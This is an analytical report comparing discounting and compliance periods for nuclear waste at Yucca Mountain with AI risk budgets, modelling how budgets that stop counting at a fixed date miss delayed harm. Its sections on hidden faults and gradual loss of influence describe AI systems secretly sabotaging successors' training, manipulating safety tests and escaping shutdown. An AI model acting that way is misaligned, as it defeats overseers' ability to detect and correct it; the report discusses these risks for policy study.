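| Yearly rate | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 19 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 10^128 |
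| 1% | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 10^43 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1.1 | 1 in 1.6 | 1 in 22,000 |

A regulator who discounted future deaths at 3 per cent a year would have no reason to look as far ahead as 10,000 years. After about 234 years, when almost every waste package should still be sealed, a death would count for less than a thousandth of a death today.

Discounting can hide large numbers of deaths. In 1985, EPA was willing to accept 1,000 deaths over 10,000 years. If one person died every ten years, the discounted total at 3 per cent would be about 3.3 deaths. If the deaths continued at that rate for a million years, 100,000 people would die, but the discounted total would still be about 3.3.

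The foreword to the National Academy of Public Administration report rejects ordinary discounting for the far future, noting that it can reduce the value of the earth to almost nothing within several hundred years. KASAM reported that people had tried discounting in nuclear waste policy and mostly found it untenable when applied to lives and health.

#### Cowen and Parfit's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. They imagine a young person who is about to die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the deaths of everyone alive today would have counted for far less than one death in Cleopatra's time.

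Cowen and Parfit then consider the usual reasons for discounting one at a time. If a later harm is less likely, we should reduce its weight to match its probability. If later people will be richer, an extra dollar will do them less good. Neither reason justifies discounting harms by a fixed percentage every year. At a repository, for example, the chance of a release rises for hundreds of thousands of years as the packages corrode, so a discount rate meant to account for uncertainty would give late releases less weight even as they became more likely.

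In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit also considered the idea that we owe more to people close to us. He accepted that we may favour our own children when we hand out benefits, but denied that we may therefore inflict serious harm on strangers. This distinction limits what the chain of obligation can justify, since a leaking repository would harm people, not merely fail to help them. The Dutch researcher Herman Damveld, writing for the European project COWAM 2, likewise rejected the view that future lives should count for less because we know less about them. He preferred basic ethical standards that apply to everyone at any time.

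#### The case for some discounting

Refusing to discount lives also creates a paradox. Suppose a government can save one life now for $1 million or invest the money at 3 per cent. After 24 years it would have about $2 million and could save two people, if the cost of saving a life had not changed. If later lives count in full, it should wait. After another 24 years it could save four, so it should wait again, and it would never save anyone. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes the paradox.

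This is a serious argument about when to spend a budget, but it does not show that a later death is less bad. It also depends on somebody investing the money and later spending it to save lives. If DOE saved $1 million by buying cheaper waste packages, the people at the well would gain nothing unless a fund for their benefit lasted for hundreds of thousands of years.

The possibility of human extinction justifies some discounting of later doses on any view, because nobody can be harmed if nobody is alive. If humanity had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year, its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. At 1 in a million per year, its chance of surviving 400,000 years would be 67 per cent. The right weight for late doses therefore depends heavily on the annual risk of extinction, which is unknown.

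The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the correct discount rate is a reason to use a low rate for the distant future. Suppose 1 per cent and 3 per cent are equally likely to be right. The average of the weights they give to a harm 500 years away is about 1 in 290, whereas discounting at the average rate of 2 per cent gives a weight of 1 in 20,000. The average weight is close to half the weight at 1 per cent, because the 3 per cent rate adds almost nothing to it.

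### Saving lives now instead

Money spent on reducing radiation doses 100,000 years from now could instead save people today. This objection to strict long-term limits does not require valuing future lives less than present ones.

Suppose that better barriers would cost $1 billion and would cut the dose to a group of well users from 100 to 15 mrem a year for 100,000 years. Based on EPA's estimate of cancer risk, this would prevent about 4.9 deaths over the whole period for each person in the group at any one time. Suppose also that other safety programmes save one life for every $10 million, so the same $1 billion could save 100 people now.

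| People using the water | Later deaths prevented | Lives saved now by other programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 49 | 100 |
| 1,000 | About 4,900 | 100 |

If ten people use the well, spending the money on people alive today does more good than spending it on the barriers, even if every life counts equally. If 1,000 people use it, the barriers are better unless later deaths count less than about 2 per cent as much as present ones. The objection is therefore strongest for a remote repository that would expose few people, such as one in a desert.

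The comparison also assumes that the $1 billion would otherwise go to saving lives. US law reserves the fees that nuclear power companies paid for waste disposal for that use alone, so money saved on a repository would not automatically go to vaccines or safer roads. A direct trade between lives is more convincing. If making and installing extra barriers would probably kill several workers, a regulator should weigh their deaths against the later deaths the barriers would prevent, much as the public administration panel suggested for clean-up work.

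Some people would still object that those who create a hazard have a special duty to the people it harms. A factory owner usually cannot excuse poisoning a neighbour by giving the money saved to a hospital. The duty may have limits when the harm is very small and very expensive to prevent, but it weakens the case for simply adding up the lives on each side.

EPA did not use this objection to defend its looser limit. In its response to comments, EPA wrote that it had no basis to conclude that failing to license Yucca Mountain would have near-term consequences dire enough to justify compromising the safety of future generations.

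The objection can support a higher limit for the distant future, or a rule that operators need not spend unlimited money to reduce a small dose. It does not support ignoring late doses, because a regulator has to estimate the later deaths before it can tell whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The regulator also needs the power to refuse a licence if the estimate is very high.

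## AI risk budgets that stop counting at a fixed date

An AI risk budget caps the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may impose over a stated period. If the budget stops counting harm at a fixed date, it can fail in the way EPA's 2001 rule did. A company could train or release a dangerous system before that date, and the budget would not count damage that came later.

AI researchers often borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear reactor regulation, but nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI risk budgets and the compliance periods for nuclear waste. The comparison below is therefore original, and critics have not yet tested it.

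### Proposals for a budget

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that the developer may "spend". Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. Their method has four steps:

1. Set the tolerance, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. One of their examples is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.
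2. Divide the budget among the abilities the developer wants to improve. A company working on coding might give a larger share to cyberattacks.
3. Work out how each ability could lead to harm, and choose a test score above which the model needs stronger protections.
4. If the developer cannot provide those protections, halt development until it can.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. They reported in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind.

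*CENTRY* (2026) defines a risk budget as the sum of the maximum risks allowed for a system's data, hardware and models, and requires the system's total risk to stay within it. The operator estimates "at every instant" how much of the budget each part is using. The formula contains no date, so whoever estimates the risk has to decide how far ahead to look.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests capping the existential risk (human extinction or permanent loss of control) that each leading company may impose, for example at less than 1 per cent per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk "for a specific future period of time", and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

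The group illustrates the cap with a "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation might cut to about 40 per cent. Three companies that each impose a 1 per cent risk a month for 18 months would together impose about 42 per cent, so the monthly figure roughly fits the 40 per cent estimate.

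The economist Li Gan models a similar cap in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which examines whether a regulator could limit both the monthly risk and how far development falls behind schedule. In the main scenario, one policy that does both leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

The 8 per cent covers only the takeoff. Gan notes that any later risk would add to the total, and tests some versions of the model that include it. The scenario's ceiling on risk for the whole industry is about 4.9 per cent a month. If the risk stayed at that ceiling for one more year, that year alone would carry a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe.

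### Over what time existing documents count harm

Most documents that developers and governments use have no numerical risk budget. They rely on capability thresholds, which require stronger protections once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that capabilities are only an indirect measure of risk but are easier to measure than risk.

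Reviewers have criticised the lack of numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. An earlier review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored one company's framework zero on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers. It may be too early to expect good thresholds, since *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate or how to set them.

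Companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories sort models into tiers, mainly by capability, and decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result as a word such as "moderate". The Code does not specify a period in which the harm would have to occur. At least once a year, signatories review whether their safety framework suits the way they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.

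Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical budget either. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of the models it has deployed by a given date. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage that makes "a later global catastrophe" much more likely. The sabotage counts when it happens, even if the catastrophe would come much later.

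*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition has no time limit. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This reporting schedule does not limit how far ahead developers must look.

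A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths "per event or over any 12-month period". In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. AI forecasters with access to companies' code and research notes would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster at four dates within the next year.

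| Document | What it limits or measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | Probability times severity | Per year |
| AI Futures Project | Existential risk from each company | Per month, assessed over a chosen future period |
| Gan | Chance of losing control of AI | Per month, until the takeoff ends |
| Abaluck | Chance of specific disasters | 1, 3, 6 and 12 months |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Mainly capabilities | Unstated for harm; yearly review looks 12 months ahead |
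| Anthropic | Capabilities, with written risk assessments | Unstated, but includes sabotage that leads to later catastrophe |
| *California SB 53* | Deaths, injuries or damage from one incident | Unstated |
| Future of Life Institute | Deaths, injuries or damage | Per event or any 12 months |

None of these is a ten-year budget that ignores everything after that. Gan's main scenario and Abaluck's forecasts do have end dates, but truncation is mainly a danger for budgets that regulators may write later.

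A yearly or monthly limit can still cover late harm if the regulator keeps applying it and counts harm from old models as well as new ones. Damage that arrives in year 12 then falls under year 12's limit, but by that time nobody can undo the old decision. A monthly limit also does not cap the total risk. A company that imposed a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month for ten years would stay within the AI Futures Project's example, yet the total chance would reach 70 per cent.

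The 12-month period in the model bill creates a different gap. A system that killed 90 people every year for 20 years would cause 1,800 deaths without reaching 100 in any 12 months. California's definition could likewise miss harm that builds up through many small incidents.

Some published probabilities are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during a takeoff as its main case and 25 per cent as an alternative. The 25 per cent comes from forecasters' estimates of the chance of a takeover by 2100. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones supposes that the danger might arrive over two decades. Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) avoids the problem by keeping separate estimates for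 10 years, 50 years and a single event such as the invention of a new kind of AI.

Delayed harm is less of a problem in the industries that AI researchers usually copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours and British limits on the risk of death per year of a nuclear plant's operation. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* reports that US rules limit the risk to the public from each rocket launch to 1 in 10,000. A limit per flight-hour counts almost all of the harm because a flight that has landed safely can no longer crash, whereas an AI model that has caused no harm in its first year may still cause some in its tenth.

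### Harms that could arrive late

#### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot delete other people's copies.

Under the European Code, signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, since there is no reason to guard weights that anyone can download. They must monitor a model only until they retire it from the market, although downloaded copies keep working.

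The danger from those copies can grow. Campos and colleagues note that better prompts and outside tools can make a model more capable without further training, so its safety tests may understate what people can do with it five years later. Gan separates the danger of developing a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one, which continues every month even if development pauses. Nobody can reliably end the second danger once a model's weights are published.

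Releasing a model is almost certainly irreversible, because files are easy to copy. The evidence that a release will lead to catastrophe is much weaker, since defences may improve and an old model adds little danger once better ones are available to everybody. For similar reasons, the Code exempts a model from its security rules if a more capable one is already public.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organisations judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline. If ten companies each publish a similar model and compare it with the other nine, each can conclude that its own adds almost no risk. A budget for total risk would still have to count the risk from all ten.

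#### Hidden faults

A model might also have a fault that nobody notices until long after deployment. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems used inside AI companies could influence how their successors are trained and alter the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The company says irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. It also says it cannot guarantee that its precautions will always be adequate, because future systems may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

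The AI Futures Project shares this concern and suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a system could secretly shape the next one. It would also give people nine months to find faults in a model before relying on it for research, though a well-hidden fault could go unnoticed for longer.

Under the European Code, signatories must allow a safety margin in case tests miss some of what a model can do. Together these precautions show that developers, forecasters and regulators consider hidden faults plausible. They do not show that such a fault has already set a catastrophe in motion, or how long the delay would be. There is fairly good evidence that tests can miss things, but the case for long-delayed catastrophe rests mostly on reasoning about what future systems might do.

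#### Gradual loss of human influence

The AI Futures Project expects any AI takeover to involve many steps, each giving AI systems a little more power. An early sign might be that a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centre, and a late one might be a billion deaths. Governments may have lost the ability to intervene long before then.

This is the most speculative of the three harms. It rests on forecasts and argument, and the AI Futures Project describes its own early signs as somewhat vague. The European Code does include concentration of power and damage to democratic processes among the risks signatories should consider, and it treats a risk as more serious if it is irreversible.

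A budget's definition of catastrophe affects how much delayed harm it counts. Suppose people lose the ability to shut down AI systems in year 8 and the resulting deaths begin in year 15. A ten-year budget would miss this catastrophe if it counted only deaths, but would include it in year 8 if it counted the loss of control.

### How much a ten-year budget would miss

The share of harm that a budget misses depends on how long the harm takes to arrive. Suppose a budget limits the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent and counts only catastrophes that happen within ten years. Developers take risky actions at a steady rate throughout the ten years. Each action may lead to a catastrophe after a random delay that averages d years and follows an exponential distribution, which means that a catastrophe still on its way has the same chance of arriving in the next month however much time has already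 passed.

An act in year s leaves 10 − s years for the harm to arrive before the count ends. The chance that it arrives in time is 1 − e^(−(10 − s)/d). Averaging this over all the acts in the ten years gives the share of harm that the budget counts:

1 − (d/10)(1 − e^(−10/d))

Dividing the 1 per cent limit by this share gives the total risk that developers could impose without exceeding the budget.

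| Average delay | Share of harm counted | Total risk that a 1% budget admits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 37% | 2.7% |
| 50 years | 9% | 11% |

If harm usually follows within a year, the cutoff makes little difference. If the average delay is 50 years, developers could impose about eleven times the intended risk and still comply. Nobody knows the true delay, and it probably differs for each kind of harm.

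The length of the horizon matters relative to the delay before the harm. EPA's 10,000-year compliance period was the longest for any hazardous waste, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future*, but it was short compared with the time before the projected peak dose.

The exponential distribution also makes the cutoff look fairly good, because some of the harm arrives immediately. If every catastrophe came exactly 12 years after the act that caused it, a ten-year budget would count none of them. The hypothetical Design B repository passed its test in the same way, because its harm came after the cutoff.

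A fixed end date also makes late actions look safer than early ones. If harm follows a model's release by ten years on average, the budget counts 63 per cent of the harm from a model released on the first day but less than 10 per cent of the harm from the same model released a year before the end. A developer close to its limit could comply by waiting until year 9, even if waiting didn't make the model safer.

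Renewing the budget every ten years would bring some of the missed harm back into the count, but too late to prevent it. Suppose the average delay is ten years and developers use up a first budget of 1 per cent by imposing a total risk of 2.7 per cent. About 1.1 percentage points of that risk would arrive in the second decade. If the second budget was also 1 per cent and counted all harm in its own decade, it would be exceeded before anyone imposed any new risk. The regulator would then have to forbid all further risk or raise the limit.

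### Ways to count the later harm

#### Charging the whole harm to the act

A regulator could charge a developer in the year of an act for all the harm the act is expected to cause. Radiation protection already works roughly like this. If a worker inhales plutonium, the employer adds to the worker's record for the year of inhalation the committed dose, which is the dose the plutonium will deliver over the next 50 years.

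Under this method, the 1 per cent budget in the example would allow 1 per cent risk, whatever the delay, and waiting until the end of the decade would bring no advantage. An old precedent is *Risk contracts*, an online discussion about giving everyone alive in 2016 a tiny risk budget of perhaps one in a million billion. A person's best estimate of the total risk they had caused, including all the damage to the future, would be deducted from their budget. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage follows a similar principle without the numbers.

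Counting the risk from an action when a company takes it, rather than when the harm might occur, would also improve the incentives for research. The AI Futures Project admits that its monthly cap might encourage companies to keep near-term risk low without doing enough long-run safety research. If later harm counted immediately, work that made a catastrophe in year 20 less likely would reduce the risk counted against a company's cap today.

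The method's main weakness is that someone must estimate the late harm, perhaps decades ahead. Committed dose is easier to calculate, because scientists know how fast plutonium decays and roughly how fast it leaves the body. Even so, the usual calculation for adults stops after 50 years. If a regulator followed each AI system for 50 years, it would count over 99 per cent of the harm if the average delay were ten years, but only 63 per cent if it were 50.

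Responsibility for AI harm is also harder to assign than responsibility for a radiation dose. One company may publish a model, another may add tools to it, and a criminal may use the result ten years later. The regulator could count every foreseeable misuse against the first company's risk budget, but it would then need a rule to avoid counting the same harm against the second company's.

#### A second limit for later harm

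A regulator could instead keep the ten-year limit and add a separate limit for later harm, as EPA did in 2008. The table shows the total risk developers could impose under the earlier assumptions if they had to meet both limits.

| Average delay | No later limit | Later limit of 1% | Later limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 years | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 50 years | 11% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

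The total cannot exceed the sum of the two limits, however long the delay. Even a loose second limit therefore prevents the worst results, and the regulator can set it without knowing the average delay. The regulator still needs a rough estimate of how much harm will come after year 10 to tell whether a developer complies.

An AI regulator would need to justify a looser limit for later harm. It could cite growing uncertainty, as EPA did for nuclear waste, but it has no obvious equivalent of the argument that nobody may be using the well by then.

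#### A horizon based on forecasts

The National Academies tied the length of the Yucca Mountain compliance period to the stability of the rock. An AI regulator could similarly count harm for as long as forecasts are reliable, which would base the cutoff on evidence.

This would probably make the horizon for AI very short. Abaluck's longest forecasts cover 12 months, and signatories to the European Code look ahead 12 months when they review their frameworks. If a regulator counted only the harm that occurred within 12 months of each act, and harm took ten years on average to occur, it would count less than a tenth of the total, so a 1 per cent budget would allow more than 10 per cent.

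A short forecast could still work if a different kind of rule applied after it ended, as release limits do in Finland. The AI equivalent would be a limit on irreversible acts, such as publishing the weights of a model above a certain capability. A regulator can test the model's capability today without forecasting what people will do with it.

Capability thresholds have no date after which harm stops counting, an advantage their critics may overlook. But they share the weakness that the National Academies found in limits on releases, because a test score does not show how much harm will follow.

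### Where the comparison breaks down

#### A yearly peak and a running total

Yucca Mountain's standard limits the dose in each year, whereas a risk budget limits the total risk over the whole period. A repository that gives people 1 mrem a year can therefore stay within its limit for a million years. A risk budget of 1 per cent allows an average of 0.1 per cent a year over ten years but only 0.001 per cent a year over a thousand, so a regulator who extended an AI budget to a million years without raising it would forbid almost everything.

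EPA's containment requirement is a closer match to an AI budget, because it also limits a total and states the limit in terms of probability. But an operator fills a repository once and seals it, so a longer compliance period covers more of the harm from the same waste. AI companies keep training and releasing new models, so a longer budget would normally cover more models as well as more harm.

A regulator could apply the budget to the next ten years of development but count the resulting harm for 50 years. Those ten years would still share the 1 per cent, and the only harm added to the count would be harm caused by development in that period. This would remove much of the objection that a longer horizon uses up the budget. The budget would still become stricter, because it would include harm that was previously left out.

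The legal history is little help to critics of an AI budget, because the 2004 ruling depended on a clause in one Act.

#### Forecasts that fail within years

AI changes much faster than rock, and even specialists disagree about its next few years. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Gan reports that the group's forecasts for the length of the takeoff have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

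Uncertainty also matters more for AI risk budgets because the estimates are close to the proposed limits. DOE's projected doses were so far below EPA's limits that even a large error would not have changed whether the repository complied. The AI Futures Project based its limit of 1 per cent a month on what regulation might achieve, and calls the figure "enormously high" compared with aviation's one in a billion. If an estimate of AI risk could be ten times too high or too low, an estimate anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent would not show whether a developer had met a 1 per cent budget.

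This is a strong objection to trusting a precise estimate of harm in year 40, and it also applies to estimates for year 5. It is a weaker reason to leave out late harm. Ending the count at year 10 treats the probability of later harm as zero, which is hard to believe of a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

#### Later action can reduce the risk

People can repair, monitor or switch off an AI system, unlike a sealed repository. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8 per cent of the danger, enough to halve it in about eight months. However, Gan fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements and says nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

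If harm takes 50 years on average to arrive, and people find and fix the cause after an average of ten, the fix would come first in five cases out of six. Under the earlier assumptions, and with the chance of repair included in the count, a 1 per cent budget would then allow a real risk of about 2.4 per cent instead of 11.

The best defence of a short horizon is that delay may give people time to remove most of the danger from a faulty model, whereas it does little to reduce the danger from neptunium. This argument applies only where people can notice the problem and still act on it. It does not cover undetected sabotage or a gradual loss of the power to intervene, and it covers published model weights only to the extent that other defences improve. A regulator could therefore use a short horizon for reversible harm and a much longer one for irreversible harm.

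#### Who would be left to protect

A leaking repository can harm new people every year, but human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody for a later limit to protect. A yearly limit on harm to one person therefore has no clear equivalent for extinction risk, which is another reason to compare the AI risk budget with a cap on total harm.

Later risk also counts only if humanity survives the early risk. A later risk of 10 per cent would add 9.9 percentage points to the total if the early risk were 1 per cent, but only 6 if it were the AI Futures Project's 40 per cent.

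If the worst outcome is extinction, ignoring it after ten years is harder to defend than ignoring a radiation dose. An extinction in year 12 would take away almost as much of the future as one in year 9. It would also kill most of the people alive today, so the arguments for owing less to distant generations would not apply to them. Even at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a death in year 12 would have about 70 per cent of the weight of a death now.
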